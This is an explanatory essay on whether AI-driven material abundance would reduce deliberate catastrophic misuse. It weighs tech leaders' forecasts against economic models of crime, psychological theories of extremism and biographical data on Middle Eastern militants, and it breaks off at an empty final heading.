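# Would material abundance from AI reduce deliberate catastrophic misuse?

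## The claim that AI prosperity would leave fewer people seeking mass harm

Material abundance is a state in which goods, energy and services are so cheap that nearly everyone can meet their material needs. Several heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies expect AI to bring it about, and some expect a more peaceful world to follow. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to kill or harm people on a mass scale. It excludes accidents and harm from an AI system acting on its own. Some of the same company heads consider such misuse one of the main dangers of the AI they are building.

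If hardship and competition for resources drive people to violence, then fewer people should want to use AI, or anything AI helps to build, for mass killing in a world with enough for everybody. The idea is attractive because AI's benefits would then reduce one of its dangers. But the best-known forecasters of abundance have each made a narrower claim. A forecast about wars over water or oil, for example, does not cover terrorists.

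### What Hassabis, Altman and Musk forecast

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has come closest to making this claim. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked him for TIME magazine how wealth would be redistributed in a world of "radical abundance", and Hassabis replied by explaining what he meant by the phrase. If AI helps to solve fusion, batteries or superconductors, he said, energy should cost almost nothing. Desalination would then end water shortages, sea water would supply rocket fuel, and mining in space would loosen the limits on raw materials, though he thought the infrastructure for that would take decades. He argued that because resources are limited today, one party's gain eventually becomes another's loss, and he said of this scarcity, "It's not the only source, but it's a major source of conflict."

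*Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* (Perrigo, 2025), a profile in the same magazine, gives a stronger version of the claim, in which global conflicts over scarce resources "will dissipate" and a new era of peace begins. That wording is Perrigo's paraphrase, and Hassabis was more careful in the interview. He thought people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with it. On redistribution, he said he had not spent much time on the question and that top economists should.

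Hassabis also named "would-be bad actors", from individuals up to rogue nations, as one of his two main worries about AI, and proposed restricting their access to the technology. The profile adds that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities, release them gradually, and keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful ones out of public hands. In neither piece does Hassabis suggest that abundance would reduce the number of terrorists. He repeated the forecast in February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*, reports that he described a golden era in 10 or 15 years, with new medicines, new energy sources and travel to the stars, but did not mention conflict.

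Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has mostly talked about prices. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, he expected many goods to become dramatically cheaper, since the costs of intelligence and energy now limit so much. By March 2026 he was describing intelligence as a utility like water or electricity, and Fortune (2026) quoted him on a "forever deflationary world" in which gross domestic product might plummet. He discussed misuse separately in February 2026, when, according to Voice&Data, he named the misuse of open-source biological models and new forms of AI-enabled conflict among the risks that governments, institutions and civil society must manage together.

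Elon Musk's claims about AI abundance concern poverty, not violence. At Davos in January 2026 he called robotics and AI "the path to abundance for all" and, as Fortune (2026) reported, the only way he could see to give everyone a very high standard of living. He has since said that saving for retirement is pointless, a remark Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covered that April in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income."* describes his mechanism for spreading the wealth, in which robots produce so much, and costs fall so far, that everyone can afford to live well.

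Speaking to Big Think about his book *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a plentiful future would remove the need to fight over scarce resources, and added that people find it easier to be generous when they are doing well. Unlike the forecasts of cheap energy, his point about generosity concerns character. But it is about people in general, and mass murderers are so rare that people could become more generous on average without any change in those who would commit mass murder.

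### Drexler's argument from a thousandfold gain

The most developed argument comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology. He calls it "Paretotopia", after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. He first set it out in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and filled in the reasoning in a 2024 essay with the same title.

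Two parties, A and B, each hold half a unit of resources. If the total grows by half, to 1.5 units, and A takes 90 percent of it, B is left with 0.15 units, far less than it started with, and has a strong reason to fight. If the total instead grows a thousandfold and A again takes 90 percent, B ends up with 100 units, two hundred times its original holding. Drexler measures the value of these holdings by their logarithm, a common way to express diminishing returns, so each doubling of wealth adds the same value.

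Drexler admits in a footnote that, on a logarithmic scale, going from half the total to nine tenths adds the same value (ln 1.8, or about 0.59) however large the total is. He argues that greed would still lose its appeal for a psychological reason, since most people would strive harder to double an income of $100,000 than to turn a windfall of $100 million into $200 million. Risk is another reason. Under slow growth, a fair half gives A a gain of 0.41 over its starting point, and a successful grab gives 0.99. Under thousandfold growth, the figures are 6.91 and 7.50. If a failed grab returns A to its original half unit, then under slow growth A does better to try unless the chance of failure exceeds about 59 percent. Under thousandfold growth, A does better to accept half once that chance exceeds about 8 percent. Drexler doesn't give these thresholds, but they follow from his assumptions and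 show that his argument is strong if those assumptions hold.

Drexler's argument concerns bargaining among parties who want resources and fear losing them. He has individuals, companies and states in mind, and in the talk he hopes for policies that both the American military and the Chinese Communist Party could accept. His graph does not cover people whose goal is to kill others. Drexler acknowledges other gaps. The desire for power over others "remains problematic", and growth only partly eases the contest for positional goods, such as rank, which people value because others lack them. He thinks competition for land lies deep beneath the religious and ethnic hatreds of history, but that those hatreds now sustain themselves, so the effects of the competition would persist indefinitely even if it vanished completely.

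### Poverty and terrorism after 2001

An older version of the idea concerned terrorists. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many public figures called poverty a root of terrorism. According to *Poverty and Low Education Don't Cause Terrorism* (2002), a digest article from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, they ranged from President George W. Bush, a Republican, to George McGovern, a liberal Democrat who had lost the 1972 presidential election. The head of the World Bank said that terrorism would not end until poverty did.

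Within a year, the economist Alan Krueger and his co-author Jitka Malečková answered that any link between poverty, education and terrorism was "indirect, complicated, and probably quite weak", partly because many of the militants they studied were educated and comfortably off. They saw terrorism as a response to political conditions and long-standing feelings of indignity that have little to do with economics. They also thought it harmful to blame terrorism on poverty. Rich countries that give aid to stop terrorism may lose interest once the threat recedes, and the recipients learn that donors regard them as potential killers. Some groups might even turn to terrorism to attract more aid.

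Their finding does not settle the question for AI. Bush and the World Bank meant familiar kinds of aid and growth, which would lift some poor people to a modest income. Hassabis and Musk are forecasting conditions no society has lived in, and the weak relation between income and violence across the incomes seen so far could conceivably change beyond that range. But anyone relying on that possibility needs a reason to expect the change, and the forecasts of cheap energy and tireless robots are not one.

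### The steps of the inference

To get from cheap goods to fewer catastrophes, four things have to be true:

1. AI produces material abundance.
2. The abundance reaches the people who might otherwise attack.
3. It removes their motive.
4. Fewer people with a motive means much less catastrophe.

The forecasters have argued mainly for the first step, that AI will create abundance, and a reader can fully accept it while doubting the rest. Distribution is a political question, as Hassabis concedes. The argument also depends on whether the wealth reaches would-be attackers, who may live under hostile governments, in war zones or at the edge of rich societies. Average wealth across the whole population is a poor measure of their circumstances.

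The proportional reduction in potential attackers is the share that abundance reaches multiplied by the share of those whose motive it removes. If abundance reached 80 percent of potential attackers and removed the motive of half of those, the pool would shrink by 40 percent. If it reached the same 80 percent but removed the motive of only one in ten, the pool would shrink by 8 percent. Any new attackers that the transition creates, for instance among people who lose their work and standing to machines, would offset part of the gain. How much a smaller pool lowers the risk of catastrophe depends largely on how many attackers a catastrophe requires. If one is enough, cutting the pool from a hundred to fifty may reduce the risk only slightly.

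### Motive and ability

A deliberate attack that causes mass harm requires both motive, which is the willingness to attempt it for any reason, and ability, which is the skill, knowledge, money and materials to carry it out. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that people have tended not to have both. Someone able to release a plague today is probably disciplined, with a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, whereas the disturbed loner who would like to kill thousands lacks the training and patience. Amodei warns that AI could break this pattern by giving the loner the expert's skill.

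This partly supports the case for abundance. Part of what restrains Amodei's biologist is a good life that an attack would destroy, and if abundance gave everyone such a life, it might restrain the loner too. But the biologist also has a steady temperament and a respected place in a profession, which cheap goods don't provide. When Amodei lists what could drive such a person to mass murder anyway, he names pure malice, intense grievance and instability, but not lack of money.

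Abundance would also make attacks easier to carry out, unless someone controls access to the dangerous items. Money and materials are part of what an attacker needs, and cheaper equipment and expert services would lower attackers' costs too.

Even if abundance eventually removed every motive for mass murder, the ability to commit it could spread long before the abundance does. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested language models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Hassabis places his golden era 10 or 15 years away, and parts of the abundance decades away.

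Amodei does consider that people who gain the ability to cause mass harm might not want to use it. Biological attacks may not appeal to violent loners, because attackers could infect themselves, the work takes months, and the result wouldn't fulfill the military fantasy that many of them seem to have. He thinks this is "very flimsy protection", since motives change and only one person needs to have the wrong one.

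### What money could satisfy

People who misuse a technology on a large scale may seek profit, a political or religious goal, power for a state or its rulers, or destruction for its own sake. Money matters much more to some of these aims than to others.

Abundance would most clearly weaken the profit motive. Economists have found a link between low incomes and property crime, as NBER notes, and people who can get goods for almost nothing have less reason to steal or extort them, though some may still do so out of greed. But mass killing is seldom profitable, because an extortionist needs living victims who can hand something over. Although much computer crime is for money, Amodei considers cyberattacks far less likely to kill people than biological attacks. The profit motive is therefore probably a minor source of catastrophic misuse.

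The effect on states is mixed, though this is where Hassabis and Drexler are most persuasive. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) cites international relations scholars who believe that conquest brings much smaller economic gains in post-industrial economies than it used to, and that this has contributed to peace. Abundance could reduce those gains further, but it could not make every state the most powerful. Amodei treats the use of AI to seize power as a separate danger from its use for destruction, and worries about it more. The governments and companies in a position to try it already have plenty of money.

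Some political and religious movements want land, water or a share of oil revenue, and economic growth might fund a settlement with them. Others want a holy state, the expulsion of a people or revenge for a humiliation. Higher incomes would not meet those demands, though they might still influence recruits who joined for the pay.

Bostrom argues that most actors respond to ordinary incentives such as money, power, status and comfort, but that a few would act in ways that destroy civilization "even at high cost to themselves". He calls this group the apocalyptic residual. Because he defines it by what people would do and what they would sacrifice, it can include a religious fanatic as well as a nihilist. He lists several reasons somebody might destroy a city if it were easy: ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge for perceived injustice, extortion, delusion or mental illness, and curiosity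 about what would happen. Of these, only extortion is about money, though abundance might also help indirectly by funding better treatment for mental illness.

Prosperity often restrains people by giving them more to lose, but some people would seek mass harm even if they stood to lose a great deal. To restrain them, abundance would have to change what they want. Bostrom finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He suggests that halving their number would lower the risk from easily used weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent.

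## Theory: what economics and psychology predict when people become richer

Economists have mostly studied what people stand to lose by violence, while psychologists have mostly studied the desires that lead people to it. Their theories give conflicting predictions about the effect of material abundance, and even within economics the prediction depends on where the money comes from.

### The opportunity-cost model

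The economic approach comes from Gary Becker, who wanted to explain crime without a special theory of the criminal mind. His essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect more satisfaction from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals have the same basic motivation as everyone else but face different benefits and costs.

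For an attack, a simplified version of his rule is:

*B* > *W* + *pL*

*B* is the dollar value the person places on the act. Becker counts the gain from an offence as "monetary plus psychic", so *B* can include revenge, fame or the pleasure of killing as well as loot. *W* is the opportunity cost, the wages they give up while preparing the act and carrying it out. *p* is the chance that the authorities catch them and *L* is what they lose if caught, so *pL* is the expected loss. Becker's own equation also allows for attitudes to risk.

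Suppose someone earns $30,000 a year and would need a year of full-time preparation, so *W* is $30,000. They have a 50 percent chance of arrest, in which case they would lose ten years' earnings, or $300,000, and their freedom, which they value at $100,000. The right-hand side is $30,000 plus half of $400,000, or $230,000. If the attack is worth $300,000 to them, they go ahead. If their wage doubles, they would give up $60,000 to prepare and lose $700,000 if arrested. The right-hand side rises to $410,000, which is more than the attack is worth to them, so they don't go ahead.

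Someone who values the same attack at $10 million goes ahead in both cases. With these figures, only a wage above about $1.66 million a year would deter them. People in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual have a very large *B* by definition.

Even for ordinary crime, the evidence for the model is strongest where the gain is financial. Low incomes are associated with more property crime, but *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Krueger and Malečková, 2003) reports that researchers typically find no relation between economic opportunities and violent crime, including murder.

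### Wages and unearned income

When wages are higher, a person gives up more income by planning an attack instead of working. Unearned income, such as a dividend or a universal payment, arrives whether or not the person works, so it leaves *W* unchanged. If machines take over the work, *W* falls to zero. Much of the abundance that heads of AI companies forecast would be unearned, including Musk's "universal high income".

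The effect on *L* depends on whether an arrested person would lose the unearned income too. The table uses the example's assumptions to compare several ways of receiving $60,000 a year.

| Source of income | Wages forgone (*W*) | Loss on arrest (*L*) | Value of attack needed (*W* + *pL*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 wage only, for comparison | $30,000 | $400,000 | $230,000 |
| $60,000 wage | $60,000 | $700,000 | $410,000 |
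| $30,000 wage and $30,000 payment that stops on arrest | $30,000 | $700,000 | $380,000 |
| $30,000 wage and $30,000 payment that continues in prison | $30,000 | $400,000 | $230,000 |
| No job, $60,000 payment that stops on arrest | $0 | $700,000 | $350,000 |
| No job, $60,000 payment that continues in prison | $0 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

A person with no job and a payment they cannot lose faces less than a quarter of the original deterrent, even though their income is twice the original. If the payment stops on arrest, though, it deters almost as well as a wage. Real abundance could also weaken that deterrent, because when goods cost almost nothing, prisoners can have them too, and prison then takes away mainly freedom and company.

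More careful economic theory also gives no clear prediction for unearned income. In *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, Cesarini, Isen and colleagues (2025) list effects in both directions. Wealth may make imprisonment more painful, which discourages crime. But people often become more willing to take risks as they get richer, and they commit some offences, such as illegal drug use, more when they have more money to spend. Economists call these consumption offences, and a killing done for its own sake resembles them more than it resembles theft. When Cesarini and colleagues studied lottery winners in Sweden and the United States, they detected no effect of wealth on crime.

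The worked example holds *B* at a fixed number of dollars while the person gets richer, a weakness that matters for mass violence. A fixed *B* makes sense for loot but less sense for revenge, because a rich person will usually sacrifice more dollars than a poor one for the same satisfaction. If each doubling of income adds the same value, as Drexler assumes, giving up a tenth of one's income hurts as much at $300,000 a year as at $30,000 (a loss of 0.105 on the logarithmic scale in both cases). A higher wage then does nothing to discourage an avenger from taking time off to plot.

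Arrest still deters the rich more, because prison brings rich and poor down to a similar level. If life in prison is as good as life on $10,000 a year, the person on $30,000 loses about 1.1 on the same scale (ln 3) when arrested, and the person on $300,000 loses about 3.4 (ln 30). This deterrent effect is the best argument for abundance in the economic model. It applies to people who expect to survive, care about their future comfort and think they might be caught, but has little effect on someone who plans to die in the attack and places no value on the years they would lose.

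Becker also gives a reason to expect only a modest effect. Studies of seven serious crimes in the United States found that offenders usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his framework, this means that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. Becoming richer gives people more to lose but doesn't change their probability of arrest, so abundance would work through the weaker deterrent.

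### Growth that comes from capital

Becker's model takes one person's wage as given. To predict what happens to a whole society, economists also need to know how growth changes both wages and the amount there is to steal. In *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008) built a model with two productive industries, one of which depends more on capital (machines, land, oil wells), and a third activity, appropriation, which ranges from car theft to guerrilla taxation. Workers move into appropriation until a raider's average haul equals what an honest worker keeps after theft.

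In theory, growth can increase conflict when it comes from capital-intensive industries. When a labour-intensive industry prospers, wages rise relative to the wealth available to steal, and workers leave raiding for jobs. When a capital-intensive industry prospers, it draws resources away from the industry that employs most people. Wages then fall relative to the wealth available to steal, and more people turn to raiding. The extra raiding can leave everyone worse off than before the boom.

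Suppose, for example, that if a fraction *x* of workers become raiders, they steal a share 0.1√*x* of total output. Let *s* be the share of income that would go to wages if everybody worked. Dal Bó and Dal Bó's equilibrium condition then gives *x* = (0.1/*s*)². If labour's share falls from 60 to 30 percent, the fraction of workers who raid rises from 2.8 to 11.1 percent. The formula does not include the level of income, so if wages and profits both grew tenfold, the same fraction would raid.

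For the same reason, equal cash payments don't help in this model, since raiders and workers both receive them. Subsidizing wages with a tax on capital does help, because it makes work more attractive than theft. As support, Dal Bó and Dal Bó cite a study of Colombia which found that conflict rose when prices fell for coffee, which employs many people, and when they rose for oil, which employs few.

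If AI behaves like oil, producing great wealth with little labour, the model predicts more fighting over that wealth. Economists still disagree about whether AI will reduce labour's share of income that much. The model also assumes that people keep wanting more goods however much they have, which might stop being true under real abundance. The raiders in the model want property, which they would not get from a massacre or a plague. It applies to civil war and crime, which matter for catastrophic misuse mainly because wars give governments and rebels reasons to use terrible weapons.

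### Money for the means of attack

The inequality describes motive, but abundance also affects people's ability to carry out an attack. It makes an attack easier to pay for and could also give people free time, which a long project requires as much as money.

Extra wealth would enable some attacks more than others. Krueger and Malečková report figures from Nasra Hassan, a relief worker who interviewed nearly 250 Palestinian militants and their associates between 1996 and 1999. A typical suicide operation cost around $150, not counting the $3,000 to $5,000 paid to the bomber's family. Lack of money was hardly preventing such attacks, so extra wealth would do little to enable them. But when an attack needs equipment, staff and years of work, a general rise in wealth could enable some people to attempt mass harm that they could otherwise only wish for.

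Krueger and Malečková conclude that economic theory is unlikely to settle whether poverty causes terrorism. Better-off people give up higher wages when they take part, but they might still be more willing to do so. A terrorist's expected reward depends on whether the movement will win and who will benefit if it does, and educated people may expect leading positions after a victory or care more about the cause. Organizations also choose among volunteers, and they often favour the educated.

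### Relative deprivation

Some theories don't assume that absolute income matters. In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the political scientist Ted Gurr traced political violence to relative deprivation, the gap between what people believe they are entitled to and what they think they can get. He argued that this gap frustrates people, which makes them ready for violence if they can blame somebody and see a way to act.

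Gurr described several ways a gap can open between what people expect and what they have. People may lose things they still expect to keep, as in a depression. Their expectations may rise while their circumstances stay the same. Or both may improve together for years until circumstances stall and expectations keep rising. Someone who has an income of $40,000 and feels entitled to $45,000 is $5,000 short. If their income triples to $120,000 but they have come to expect $200,000, they are $80,000 short.

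On this theory, abundance would reduce violence only if it arrived about as quickly and evenly as people expected. Sharing the gains equally would help more than making them larger. Promises of plenty for all raise expectations well before anyone receives anything, so a slow or unequal transition could cause more anger than no promise at all, even if everyone's income grew. A broad, steady rise that kept up with expectations would calm people, so the theory is compatible with the optimists' view.

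Some American evidence counts against it. Krueger and Malečková describe a study of US counties in 1997, about 10 percent of which had at least one hate group, such as a chapter of the Ku Klux Klan. Counties with a wide income gap between white and black residents were no more likely to have a hate group, and local unemployment made no difference either. In 1933 Arthur Raper reported that lynchings in the American South rose when the value of the cotton crop fell, with a correlation of -0.532, but later researchers showed that the relation disappeared once they allowed for long-term trends. They also showed that lynchings did not increase in the Great Depression, when millions of people lost what they had expected to keep.

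None of these studies measured how people see their own position, which is the subject of Gurr's theory. A county's income gap is weak evidence of what its residents feel they deserve. But if perceived deprivation drives violence, some sign of that effect should appear when an economy collapses, and none appears in these records.

### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch gave a different reason why growth can disappoint in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Factories can make more cars, but only one person can be the richest in town. Hirsch called being the richest a positional good, along with high rank, the best address and admission to the most selective university. If everyone tries harder to get these goods, the extra effort gains them nothing overall, just as nobody in a crowd sees better when everyone stands on tiptoe.

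As material goods become cheap, people have more time and money to compete for status, but the competition cannot have more winners than before. Abundance would leave the losers' frustration unchanged or make it worse. Wealth would also stop being a mark of success for people who had relied on it, since everybody would have plenty.

Notoriety is a positional good too. An attacker who wants to be remembered as the worst killer in history has to outdo earlier ones, and rising incomes neither satisfy that wish nor make it harder to hold. But Hirsch was writing about consumers and employees, and his theory does not explain why a few people who lose the contest for rank would commit murder when nearly all of them don't.

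The number of good positions can also grow, because people can join different communities that admire different things. Someone who ranks low at work may rank high in a chess club or a choir. If abundance gave people the leisure to form more of these communities, more people could rank high in at least one. Hirsch's theory would be undermined if contests for status grew milder as societies grew richer, or if people stopped caring about rank once they had enough to live on.

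### The significance quest

Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues (2022), in *Significance-Quest Theory*, give a more specific account of how a wish for recognition becomes violent. They argue that everyone needs to matter to the people whose respect they want. This need is stronger in some people than in others and usually stays in the background, but humiliation, rejection, failure or a chance of glory can activate it. The person then looks for a way to prove their devotion to something their group values. Their choice depends on the group's stories about how people earn respect, and on a network of people who confirm those stories and reward those who live by them.

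A need for recognition can therefore lead someone to scientific work or to a suicide mission. *Living on the Edge*, an article published by ISSEP, a society for existential psychology, illustrates this with cases ranging from terrorists to Nobel laureates. Violence also requires a story that makes killing honourable and, usually, other people who accept that story. In *Socioideology*, Ellenberg and Kruglanski (2026) extend the account to recent lone and younger attackers and to online radicalization, and argue that ideology and social influence have become inseparable.

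The theory predicts more extremism if abundance takes away respected roles faster than people can find new ones, and less if the reverse happens. For many people a job is a main source of respect, and a payment that replaces the wage may not replace the respect. Kruglanski and colleagues cite the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who attribute rising suicide among less educated white Americans more to the loss of meaning and pride than to the loss of money. They also cite an experiment on gun use in which people who expected to lose their jobs shot more unarmed targets, though the effect appeared mainly in men who accepted a story linking guns with masculine power. But a society in which everyone had time for sport, science, care or art might offer more ways to matter than the present one.

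Some of the evidence for this account comes from studies of real extremists. Detained members of a Sri Lankan militant organization who felt less significant were more supportive of armed struggle. Among people who had committed ideological crimes in the United States, those who had failed at work, been rejected or been abused were more likely to have used violence. In one experiment, American students who recalled a humiliation held their political views more strongly, whether they were Democrats or Republicans. This shows an effect on conviction, but not that humiliation leads people to kill.

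The results are weaker across the whole literature. *The significance quest theory and the 3N model*, a systematic review of 84 studies, counts 74 findings in favour of the theory's predictions and 29 against. Studies find fairly consistently that people who want significance more are more extreme. There is only mixed evidence that *losing* significance makes people extreme, which is the link that a warning about lost jobs depends on.

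Wood and Hales (2024), in *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism*, pooled 248 results from 75 samples, with about 30,000 participants, on needs such as belonging, self-esteem and respect. They found no significant overall association with extremism. People whose needs were satisfied were slightly less extreme (a correlation of -0.09), and people who strongly desired these things were somewhat more extreme (0.21). Satisfaction accounts for under 1 percent of the variation in extremism, and desire for about 4 percent. Even an abundance that satisfied everyone's need for respect might therefore change extremism very little. But surveys like these include few people who are close to committing mass murder, and the pattern could differ among them.

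The theory is hard to refute because both failure and opportunity can activate the need, and almost any act can satisfy it. It would lose most of its relevance to abundance if people who lost respected work were no more drawn to violence than similar people who kept it, or if money alone calmed the people who had lost such work.

### Commitments that people will not sell

All the theories so far describe people who want something for themselves, even if only respect. In an article on political violence, the anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Jeremy Ginges propose that moral commitment to a group's sacred values drives people to take part. They reject the standard view that people take part only when they receive some private benefit. In this research, a sacred value is one that a person refuses to exchange for any amount of money or other material benefit. It may be religious,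 such as holy law, or secular, such as national independence.

An economist could object that a sacred value is just a very large *B*, since Becker's "psychic" income can include it. But the two descriptions predict different responses to an offer of money. If the value has a high price, adding money to a deal should make the deal at least a little more acceptable, whereas if the person considers any price an insult, adding money should make it less acceptable.

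*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises under discussion. Forty-six percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and about four in five of the refugees also said that no benefit to their people could justify the compromise. The researchers called these participants moral absolutists.

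Participants were randomly given one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one student experiment, the basic version created two states but required Palestinians to give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The sweetened version added $1,000 a year from Israel to every Palestinian family for ten years. The symbolic version instead had Israel formally give up what it believed to be its sacred right to the West Bank. Participants then reported their anger or disgust and how much they thought their people would support violence against the deal.

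Money reduced opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both outrage and support for violence among absolutists. This held for both settlers and refugees. In some versions the incentive was a life of "peace and prosperity" free of violence, which comes close to what forecasters of abundance promise. Symbolic concessions with no material value cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three quarters, and roughly halved the odds that absolutist refugees would feel joy at news of a suicide attack.

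*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) reports a more qualified result from 1,997 Iranians recruited online, most of them male and university-educated. In the experiment on nuclear energy, 14 percent held the programme sacred. Offering them $40 billion for Iran, or threatening further sanctions, lowered their approval of a deal to end the programme and raised the anger they expected, although the effect on approval was only just statistically significant. In the experiment on nuclear weapons, 13 percent held the programme sacred, but neither money nor threats made any difference to them. People may therefore refuse to give up a commitment for money without the offer making them angrier. The incentives also failed to win over participants who did not hold the programme sacred.

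These were reactions to imaginary deals, but Gómez and Atran (2017), in *The devoted actor's will to fight*, studied 56 Kurdish and Sunni Arab fighters on the front line against the Islamic State in Iraq, more than half of whom had been wounded. Asked to choose between a sacred value, such as an independent Kurdistan, and a group they felt at one with, 59 percent put at least one value above their own family, and they were willing to sacrifice more than the other fighters. In a similar test in Spain, more than 77 percent of participants chose family. The sample of fighters is small, and they were fighting an extremist army, so sacred values can motivate people to resist mass killers as well as to commit mass killing.

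The experiments do not imply that abundance would provoke the devout, because they offered money in exchange for giving up a commitment, whereas cheap energy and medicine would come with no such condition. The finding that material gain does not persuade people to give up the commitment still applies. Sheikh (2013) also reports that people with sacred values are often insensitive to quantity, which suggests that a much richer offer would work no better than a modest one. Abundance should therefore have little effect on attackers of this type, unless it changes how many people come to hold violent causes sacred. A comfortable, secure childhood might change that number, but the experiments did not test this, since their participants were adults with settled commitments.

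Some evidence also suggests that sacred values are less rigid than the people who hold them claim. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who react with outrage to a forbidden trade often accept it once somebody presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two important values. If that applies to violent commitments, wealth could help by paying for a settlement that leaders then describe in moral terms. Atran and Ginges's theory would be weaker if committed militants regularly gave up their cause as their incomes rose, without winning any concession on it. The theory also leaves out much of Bostrom's residual, because a nihilist or a person in a delusion may have no sacred value for anyone to respect.

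### Predictions for a richer world

Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same person. A recruit may join for the pay, stay for the respect and eventually come to believe in the cause, and prosperity could have a different effect at each stage. Even so, the theories make conflicting predictions about things researchers can observe.

| Theory | Prediction under material abundance | What would count against it |
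|---|---|---|
| Opportunity cost, with higher wages | Less violence, mainly where the gain is money | Better-paid work has no effect on violence |
| Opportunity cost, with unearned income | No clear change, or more violence if work disappears | Cash without work reduces violence as much as a job does |
| More to lose | Less violence among people who expect to survive and fear arrest | Richer people are no easier to deter |
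| Capital-intensive growth (Dal Bó and Dal Bó) | More fighting over wealth if labour's share falls | Booms that employ few people bring no extra conflict |
| Money for the means | More willing people able to attempt costly attacks | Would-be attackers with money get no further than those without |
| Relative deprivation (Gurr) | Less violence if gains are even and match expectations, more if they disappoint | Violence follows absolute income and ignores gaps and disappointments |
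| Positional goods (Hirsch) | No relief for status grievances, and possibly sharper contests | Rivalry over status fades as everyone grows richer |
| Significance quest (Kruglanski) | More extremism if people lose respected roles, less if they find new ones | Loss of respected work has no effect, or money alone makes up for it |
| Sacred values (Atran and Ginges) | Little change among the committed | Militants abandon their cause for material gain alone |

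## Biographical records: the income and education of people who joined violent groups

Researchers have studied the backgrounds of people who joined violent groups using obituaries, security-service reports and one militant organization's own entry forms. In most of these records, members are about as well off as their neighbours or better off, and they usually have more schooling. If poverty were the main reason people join, members should be poorer than their neighbours, so this counts heavily against the idea that ending poverty would leave such groups without members. It is weaker evidence about who *wants* to join, because groups turn many volunteers away.

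### Militants in Lebanon, the West Bank and Gaza

Krueger and Malečková studied Hezbollah, a Shiite organization formed in Lebanon in 1982 to fight the Israeli occupation of the south. They had biographies of 129 members of its military wing who died between 1982 and 1994, perhaps as many as a third of its fighters in those years. Eli Hurvitz of Tel Aviv University had taken the details from Hezbollah's weekly newspaper. They compared these members with 120,796 people in the same age range, 15 to 38, from a 1996 survey of Lebanese households.

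The economist Claude Berrebi made a similar comparison in *Evidence about the Link Between Education, Poverty and Terrorism among Palestinians*. He used 285 biographies of militants from magazines that Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad and the Palestinian National Authority published between 1987 and 2002.

| | Poor | Secondary schooling or more | Some higher education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah fighters | 28% | 47% | 14% |
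| Lebanese aged 15 to 38 | 33% | 38% | 15% |
| Palestinian militants | 16% | 96% | 65% |
| Palestinian population | 31% | 51% | 15% |

The Hezbollah figures on poverty are weak. Krueger and Malečková could establish whether a fighter was poor in only 50 cases, and 14 of those fighters (28 percent) were. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 40 percent, so the fighters may have been richer or poorer than other Lebanese. When the comparison was limited to Beirut and mainly Shiite districts, a 30-percentage-point fall in poverty was associated with a 15 percent rise in participation. But the researchers filled gaps in the biographies with average values, which makes such estimates look more precise than they are.

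The fighters' schooling was also more mixed than the table suggests. They were more likely than the general population to have reached secondary school, but 22 percent had no more than basic literacy, compared with 13 percent of the population. Hezbollah evidently used untrained foot soldiers as well as educated specialists. These men most often died attacking military posts, and only three died in suicide attacks, so the sample is mostly guerrillas, with few people who set out to kill civilians.

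The gap is much wider among Palestinians. The militants were half as likely to be poor as other Palestinians and four times as likely to have some higher education. The same pattern appears among suicide bombers alone, though Berrebi knew the poverty status of only 48 of them. The magazines ran these biographies as tributes, and their editors may have preferred impressive subjects or exaggerated the facts. But Nasra Hassan, the relief worker who interviewed Palestinian militants in the late 1990s, reported that none of the bombers she learned about was uneducated or desperately poor, many had middle-class jobs, and two were the sons of millionaires.

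These shares put a rough ceiling on how much ending poverty could reduce membership by itself. If every poor member joined because of poverty and would otherwise have stayed at home, the Palestinian groups would have had 16 percent fewer members without poverty, and Hezbollah about 28 percent fewer. The ceiling would be higher if comfortable people joined out of anger at the poverty of others. Abundance would also make the middle class much richer, and these biographies don't show how an engineer with a decent salary would behave if that salary rose tenfold.

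Krueger and Malečková also looked at attackers from a richer society. The Jewish Underground was a network of Israeli settlers whose attacks killed 23 Palestinians and injured 191 between 1980 and 1984. Its members also tried to blow up the Dome of the Rock in Jerusalem, one of the holiest shrines in Islam. The 27 people closely involved included teachers, engineers, entrepreneurs, a chemist and a combat pilot. In *Education, Poverty, Political Violence and Terrorism* (2002), an earlier version of the work, Krueger and Maleckova described these settlers as coming "overwhelmingly from high-paying occupations". They did not systematically compare the settlers with other Israelis, but the list of occupations is hard to reconcile with the idea that such people act from need.

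### Jihadist attackers and engineers

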